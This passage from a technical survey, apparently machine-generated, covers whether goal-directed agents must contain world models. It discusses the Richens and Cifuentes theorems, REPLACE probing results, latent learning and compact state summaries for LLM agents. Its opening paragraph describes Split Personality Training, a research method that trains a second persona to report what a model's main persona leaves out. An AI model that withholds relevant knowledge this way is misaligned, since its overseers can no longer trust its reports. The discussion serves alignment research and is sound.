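*Split Personality Training* uses this separation by training a second persona into a model to report what the main persona leaves out. Both personas share a network, so the second has direct access to the model's internal states, whereas other methods train a separate decoder to interpret them. The training labels are still ambiguous, however, so the second persona could learn to say what an honest person would say in its place.

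*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) includes the evaluator's quality in the training input. The model learns how its responses should vary with the evaluator's reliability, and at deployment users ask for the behavior an ideal evaluator would approve. This works only if the model extends the pattern beyond the evaluators it has seen. The arithmetic models made this kind of extension only when their sources were suitably related.

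Asking for a better character also can't give the model information it lacks. In the game with two boxes, a user could ask the model to play like someone who wins every time. The model would open a box at random and predict a prize with high confidence.

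## Whether pursuing goals forces a model of the world

An imitator needs the variables that shape its source's behavior, and these may leave out much of the environment. An agent that has to reach goals might need more, and researchers have long disagreed about how much. In 1970, Conant and Ashby tried to prove that anything that can control a system is in some sense a model of that system. In 1991, Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so an agent can behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses, without explicit representations.

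Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that under the 1970 theorem, even a policy that always takes the same action counts as a model. Their own theorem is harder to satisfy trivially. They prove that if an agent can reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its policy contains enough information to calculate how the environment responds to actions.

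### The premises

For this theorem, a world model is an estimate of the transition probabilities P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), where P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. An encoding of the current state alone, like the board in Othello-GPT, would not qualify. The theorem has four premises:

1. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent always observes the state, the transition probabilities never change, and every state is reachable from every other.
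2. A goal is a sequence of subgoals. Each subgoal asks for certain states or actions now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also offer several sequences as alternatives, joined by "or". Its depth *n* is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence.
3. The agent receives the goal as an input and always takes the same action for the same history and goal.
4. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If the best agent succeeds 80 percent of the time and δ is 0.25, the agent must succeed at least 60 percent of the time.

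Nothing here concerns the agent's architecture or the trajectories it learned from. The theorem states that anyone who can query such an agent can calculate an estimate P̂ whose error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

### Reading a probability from choices

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and watching its first action. Suppose a taxi that tries to cross a certain drawbridge gets across 30 percent of the time. The agent's goal is to do one of two things:

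- Turn left first, then get across at most *k* times in ten attempts.
- Turn right first, then get across more than *k* times in ten attempts.

After each attempt, the taxi has to return to the bridge. The first turn commits the agent to one of the alternatives, so a good agent picks the more likely one. The table shows which turns the fourth premise allows.

| *k* | Chance of at most *k* crossings | First turn, no failures (δ = 0) | First turn, δ = 0.5 |
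|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | Right | Right |
| 1 | 15% | Right | Right |
| 2 | 38% | Right | Either |
| 3 | 65% | Left | Either |
| 4 | 85% | Left | Left |

The perfect agent switches from right to left at *k* = 3, which gives an estimate of 0.3. The weaker agent may switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate could be 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives an estimate of the whole transition function.

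Each attempt takes two subgoals and the first turn takes one, so *N* attempts need a depth of 2*N* + 1. A depth of 51 therefore allows 25 attempts. At that depth, the error for a transition with a probability of 0.5 is at most √(0.5/50) = 0.1 if the agent always does as well as the best possible agent (δ = 0), and at most about 0.14 if δ = 0.5. If δ = 0.99, a depth of 5,001 gives the same limit of 0.1.

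Rare events are harder to recover. For a probability of 0.01 and a depth of 51, the error bound is 0.02 even for a perfect agent, twice the probability itself. Since 25 attempts produce no crossings 78 percent of the time, the agent would always bet on that outcome, and the estimate would be zero. The bound is zero if an outcome is certain or impossible. In Manhattan, a legal turn always leads to the same intersection, so any agent that met the premises would reveal the street map exactly.

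Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on trajectories from a random policy, using longer trajectories to make the agents more competent. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the fourth premise. The average error of the recovered model was still low, and it fell roughly as 1/√*n* as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. The premise therefore seems stricter than necessary, at least in a small environment with broad training data.

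### Goals that reveal nothing

A second theorem shows that if an agent is optimal only for goals about the next state, its policy can't be used to bound any transition probability. If the agent turns left to cross a bridge, left is at least as likely to work as right, but the chances could be 90 and 80 percent or 2 and 1 percent.

Neither theorem covers an agent whose only goals are to reach one state eventually, like a taxi with a single address. Such goals have no deadline in this framework, so an agent that wandered at random would be certain to reach any address eventually, and its success would not be evidence that it knew the streets. A deadline or a penalty per turn would make the task more demanding.

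### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the premises. The agent may choose actions at random, and it may see only observations that depend on the state rather than the state itself.

For randomized agents, one looks for the value of *k* at which the agent begins to favor the other alternative. With *N* attempts, the error is at most

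√(2P(1 − P)*L*/*N*) + 2*L*/(3*N*) + 1/*N*, where *L* = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)).

The next table compares the two bounds for a probability of 0.5 and 25 attempts.

| δ | Agent that never randomizes | Agent that may randomize |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | No bound |

The proof fails at δ = 0.5 because an agent could then toss a coin for every either-or goal. Exactly one of the alternatives comes true if the agent keeps attempting the crossing, so a coin toss succeeds half the time, which is at least half the success rate of the best choice.

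Surprisingly, the extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof don't require skillful navigation. After the first action, an agent can move at random until it has made enough attempts. It only has to know which alternative is more likely, and it may reach the goal without being able to tell that it has. If the agent were penalized for taking too long, moving at random might no longer be optimal, and the result might not hold.

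The goals must also refer to the real states. If they refer only to observations and all states look alike, an optimal agent needs no knowledge of the transitions. In less extreme cases, what an agent must learn from goals about observations is an open problem. This matters for latent variables because a reward calculated from camera images is a goal about observations, and it does not by itself require an agent to distinguish a diamond from a convincing picture of one.

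Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. Suppose an agent would rather bet on three failed crossings in a row than on one success, but prefers one success to four failures in a row. If *p* is the chance of getting across and the agent always picks the likelier alternative, then

(1 − *p*)⁴ ≤ *p* ≤ (1 − *p*)³,

which puts *p* between 0.276 and 0.318. Goals with just two alternatives like these reduce the error at a rate of log *n*/*n*. This improves on the general 1/√*n* bound of Richens and colleagues, though for perfect agents their own procedure already achieves about 1/*n*.

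### From the policy to the network

Because a network's policy is a function of its activations, Richens and colleagues infer that the activations of any sufficiently general agent must encode a world model. This is true only in a weak sense. Their procedure gives the agent many goals and records one choice for each. An agent could in principle store a table of the correct first turn for every value of *k*. The whole table determines the chance of getting across the bridge, but no single entry contains that chance, and nobody could change the chance by editing a single vector.

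Ordinary probes can't answer this question either. The probes in earlier sections read variables that differ between inputs, such as a taxi's position. A transition probability is the same for every input from one environment, so a probe has no variation to learn from. Any estimate of that probability would be stored in the weights.

A table quickly becomes impractical because the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth. An agent that handles goals it has never trained on probably reuses some estimates across goals. That is a good reason to expect a compact world model, but the theorem doesn't prove that the agent has one. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they don't prove that the agent uses the model to plan, or anything deeper about what the agent knows.

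They also argue that interventions on activations risk circular reasoning, because an agent that responds sensibly to an edited state must already have had a causal world model. This objection seems too strong for experiments like the Othello edits. The researchers did not assume the model would respond sensibly. The edits could have failed, so their success was evidence about how the network computes its moves.

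The two kinds of test can also disagree in the other direction. An agent might have an accurate model but plan badly with it. It would then not satisfy the fourth premise, and the extraction procedure might recover nothing, but a probe might still find the states that the agent tracks.

For most of the agents in earlier sections, the premise least likely to hold is the one about the range of goals. The proof needs only a small family of goals for each transition, but the agent must be competent at all of them. The CoinRun agents had a single goal, so the theorem does not apply to them.

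### Three levels of abstraction

An agent with one goal can often ignore differences between states. *Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (Li, Cao and Cheung, 2024) uses a classification from reinforcement learning to describe how much the agent can ignore. An abstraction φ maps each state to a simpler one, and each level of the classification has its own condition for merging two states *s*₁ and *s*₂.

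| What the abstraction preserves | Name in the paper | Condition for φ(*s*₁) = φ(*s*₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | World-irrelevant | Every action gives the same reward and the same chance of reaching each abstract state |
| Action values | Q\*-irrelevant | Q\*(*s*₁, *a*) = Q\*(*s*₂, *a*) for every action *a* |
| Best action | π\*-irrelevant | π\*(*s*₁) = π\*(*s*₂) |

Here Q\*(*s*, *a*) is the highest total reward an agent can expect after taking action *a* in state *s*, and π\* is an optimal policy. The names are confusing, since a "world-irrelevant" abstraction is the one that preserves how the world works. Like the Markov representations discussed earlier, it keeps enough information to predict rewards and its own next value.

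Each of the three levels preserves less than the one before. An agent can use an abstraction that preserves dynamics to calculate the action values, and then use those values to find the best action. The reverse is generally impossible. An agent that keeps only the best action can't tell how bad a mistake would be, and one that keeps only the action values can't predict the next state.

Li and colleagues note that the levels nearly coincide in Othello, because the set of legal moves reveals most of the board. Finding a representation of the board in a model that predicts legal moves therefore can't show whether the model learned the world in general or just what its task required. They designed a task called REPLACE to separate the levels.

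### REPLACE

In REPLACE, a language model reads a description of objects in a row of containers, along with the desired arrangement. It then writes a list of actions. The model can move left or right by one container, pick up an object from the container it is at, or put down an object it is holding.

In one example, the agent is at a basket that holds a toy creature and a letter. The creature should stay there, and the agent should end up holding the letter and a key, which is currently one container to the left. A beer two containers away from the key also has to move. The best next action is to pick up the letter, and to choose it, the agent needs to know only that the letter is the next object and that it is here. To calculate the action values, the agent also needs to know its own location, what is nearby, what it is holding and which containers it still has to visit. To predict the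 effects of any sequence of actions, it needs to know the location of every object. None of this depends on the containers' names.

Before fine-tuning, Llama2-13b solved 3 percent of the problems with two worked examples in its prompt. After fine-tuning on 10,000 problems with good solutions, it solved 88 percent. Li and colleagues trained two-layer probes on its activations at the last position in the text, from which it predicts the next word. They report a recovery rate,

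max(score − β, 0) / (1 − β) × 100,

where β is the score for random guessing. This works like Garg's share of headroom, with a much weaker floor.

| Variable | Coarsest level that needs it | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of the containers | None | 21 | 18 |
| Location of every object | Dynamics | 4 | 8 |
| Agent's location | Action values | 17 | 98 |
| Objects within reach | Action values | 44 | 91 |
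| Objects the agent is holding | Action values | 32 | 29 |
| Containers left to visit | Action values | 0 | 59 |
| Next object to move | Best action | 12 | 80 |
| Direction of the next object | Best action | 18 | 92 |

Fine-tuning mostly strengthened variables that help with the goal. The same pattern appeared in other models and in a version of the task with a grid of rooms. The variable for what the agent is holding is an exception. The paper counts it as successfully recovered, although its recovery rate was only 29 after fine-tuning, slightly lower than before. An agent needs this information to put the object down, so either the probe missed the encoding or the model looks it up in the text when needed.

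The model can look up some variables. When the researchers gave the probe the activations at the words for the objects, it recovered the objects' current locations at a rate of about 95, and adding the activations at the last position did not improve this. The locations were still in the network, but the model had not copied them to the position where it chose its next word. Li and colleagues describe the general state as suppressed while the model writes the plan, which is more accurate than calling it lost.

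They also changed the task so that the objects' colors, which had been irrelevant to the goal, mattered. The agent could now paint objects and had to match the desired colors. The recovery rate for whether a nearby object had the wrong color rose from 0 to 37.7, while the rate for the colors themselves stayed near zero. The model apparently encoded whether the color was wrong, which its next action depended on, and not the color itself. This is some of the most direct evidence that the goal determines which variable a model learns, although the new action also changed the training plans. The study has no interventions, so it can't show that the model uses what the probes found.

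### Fine-tuning on worse plans

In an appendix to the paper, Li and colleagues tested policy quality directly by fine-tuning Llama3-8b on training plans with added random legal moves that don't lead toward the goal. The table shows average recovery rates.

| Variables that the level needs | Efficient plans | Plans with random moves |
|---|---|---|
| Full state, including names | 28.5 | 25.5 |
| Dynamics | 30.6 | 27.4 |
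| Action values | 73.0 | 63.3 |
| Best action | 87.8 | 72.1 |

The model trained on worse plans encoded the goal-related variables less clearly, which makes sense because those variables predicted its training data less well. It did not encode the general state any better. Li and colleagues conclude that random exploration doesn't lead to a more general abstraction.

That seems to conflict with the Manhattan results, where the model trained on random walks encoded the taxi's position far better than the others. The results probably differ because random moves depend on different parts of the state in each setting. In REPLACE, whether a move is legal depends on the agent's location and the objects within its reach or in its hands, so a model can predict random legal moves perfectly without tracking a crown three containers away. In Othello, a random move depends on nearly the whole board,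 and in Manhattan it depends on the current intersection.

The REPLACE model's prompt also included the initial state, whereas the taxi models had to learn the map from many rides. Low policy quality therefore helps a model learn a variable only if the additional actions depend on that variable. The REPLACE experiment used one language model and one way of adding random moves, so a larger share of random moves might have had a different effect.

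### Information with no use yet

In experiments from the early twentieth century, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored mazes and ignored the food and water there. When the experimenters later put them back hungry or thirsty, they rushed to the right places. Psychologists call this latent learning, which means learning information that is irrelevant to the current task but may be useful for a later one. (The "latent" here refers to the learning, not to a latent variable.)

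Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues argue in *Latent learning* (2025) that neural networks mostly lack this ability when they learn by adjusting their weights. Their formal sketch uses an input *x*, a task cue *t* and the correct output *f*(*x*, *t*). For an agent, *x* could be the name of a maze and a record of what the agent saw and did there, *t* an object to find, and *f*(*x*, *t*) the best next step. Suppose a model trains on *x* with task *t*, and learns another task *t*′ from other examples. It could then solve *t*′ for this *x* if its input included the full record. They claim that training on *x* with *t* will not generally store the answer to *t*′ for later use, when the record is no longer in the input.

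The best-known example in language models is the reversal curse. A model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" can learn to answer "Who did Plato teach?" but may fail on "Who taught Aristotle?" If the sentence is in its prompt, the model can answer both questions. Similarly, the models trained on the invented biographies discussed earlier memorized every fact about a person but often could not retrieve one from the name alone.

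Lampinen and colleagues propose storing past experiences and bringing the relevant ones back into the model's input. They tested this with an oracle that always retrieves a relevant experience, and it improved generalization on many of their tasks. This shows what good retrieval could achieve, but a real system would also have to find the right experience. The models also had to learn to use the retrieved experiences, and training examples that required using information from earlier in the same example were important for this.

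The alternative is to generate extra training data that states the implications, such as the reversed sentence, but this requires someone to predict which tasks will matter, which storing the record avoids. The paper also notes exceptions in which language models combined facts from separate training documents without seeing them again, though usually with low accuracy.

An agent that stores its whole history and consults it for each new goal could satisfy the premises of the theorem about general agents. The transition probabilities could then be recovered from its policy, but the information could be in the stored records rather than the network.

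### State summaries for language-model agents

Language-model agents usually keep a record of this kind during a task, since their input contains everything they have seen and done so far. How much of it do they need? In November 2026, Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, replaced the history with a summary that a short program updates after each step:

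*s*_t = φ(*s*_{t−1}, *o*_t, *a*_{t−1}).

The new summary *s*_t depends only on the previous summary, the latest observation *o*_t and the last action. The agent, GPT-5.6 Luna, stayed the same throughout. Another copy of the model proposed and revised programs, and a genetic algorithm kept the best ones. A program qualified only if the agent kept at least 90 percent of its original success rate on the training tasks.

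This standard is weaker than the one for sufficient representations in earlier sections, which must predict the target as well as the full history does. The agent may act differently with the summary than with the full history, as long as it succeeds about as often. Chittepu and colleagues prove that every summary that closely preserves the agent's behavior also meets this standard, so it can allow a shorter summary than preserving behavior would.

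They searched for a separate program for each of ten task families, six in a simulated household and four in a simulated science laboratory. The table shows four of these programs, tested on new instances.

| Task family | Success with full history | Success with summary | Change in input length | What the summary keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an object somewhere | 100% | 96% | −71% | Current and target locations, places searched, object in hand, stage of the task |
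| Put two objects somewhere | 90% | 86% | −7% | Mostly recent history |
| Classify things | 50% | 44% | −57% | Things found and their locations |
| Experiment with forces | 42% | 75% | +5% | Mostly recent history |

The individual success rates are noisy because each family has only 12 to 47 test instances. On the forces tasks, the agent with the full history scored from 42 to 92 percent in different runs. Across all families and three runs, the summaries changed success by +1.7 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.8 to +5.3.

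The contents of the summaries closely follow the goals. Other household summaries track whether an object is clean, hot or cold, and one of the science summaries tracks stages of development. The agent also relied on this information. When the researchers hid one group of fields at a time, success fell significantly for seven of the eight groups, by up to 36.1 points.

The two families with almost no savings may need more information, or the search may have failed to find a good program. The method doesn't prove that any summary is as short as possible.

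These short summaries don't contradict the theorem about general agents. They record the situation in one episode, such as which cupboards the agent has searched. The agent's knowledge of what happens when it opens a cupboard or heats an apple comes from its weights, which the experiment did not change. A summary for one family can therefore omit most of the current state while the model still has broad knowledge of how actions work.

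### More goals or more data

The earlier formula for the cost of ignoring a variable extends to agents with several goals. If a model receives the goal *G* as an input and predicts the action *Y* from information *X*, ignoring a variable *Z* costs

I(*Y*; *Z* | *X*, *G*) = Σ P(*g*) I(*Y*; *Z* | *X*, *G* = *g*),

where the sum runs over the goals *g*. Suppose a rat sees water in the left or right arm of a maze, each equally likely, and later chooses an arm. If it is thirsty, it always goes to the water, and otherwise it chooses at random. A model that predicts its choice gains one bit from the water's location if the rat is always thirsty, 0.01 bits if it is thirsty in one episode out of a hundred, and nothing if it is never thirsty. Millions of additional recordings of rats that aren't thirsty would not change this, however thoroughly they explored.

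The variety of goals in training determines which facts are useful for choosing actions, but a model can learn those facts only if its trajectories are varied enough to reveal them. Adding goals can't compensate for missing data. If every recorded ride goes around the center of town, asking the model to drive to the center won't teach it which streets lead there.

This division changes if the model must also predict observations, because knowing the water's location then helps it predict even if the rat is never thirsty. Training on observations can therefore preserve information for future goals, though the reversal curse suggests that the model may store it in a form that suits only the original prediction task.

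Changes in the environment can require still more knowledge. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can plan for any goal using only transition probabilities, even if it doesn't know which of two variables causes the other when both change in the same step. Suppose a warning light and a barrier at the drawbridge always change together. A taxi can plan its route knowing only that. But if someone disconnects the light, the taxi has to know whether the light controls the barrier to predict whether the barrier will still move.

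A direct test of the effect of goals would keep the trajectories fixed and vary only the number of goals. The offline experiments with exploratory robot data came close to this by adding different rewards to the same recordings, but they measured only performance. Researchers could train one agent on a single reward and another on many, then probe and edit the same variables in both.
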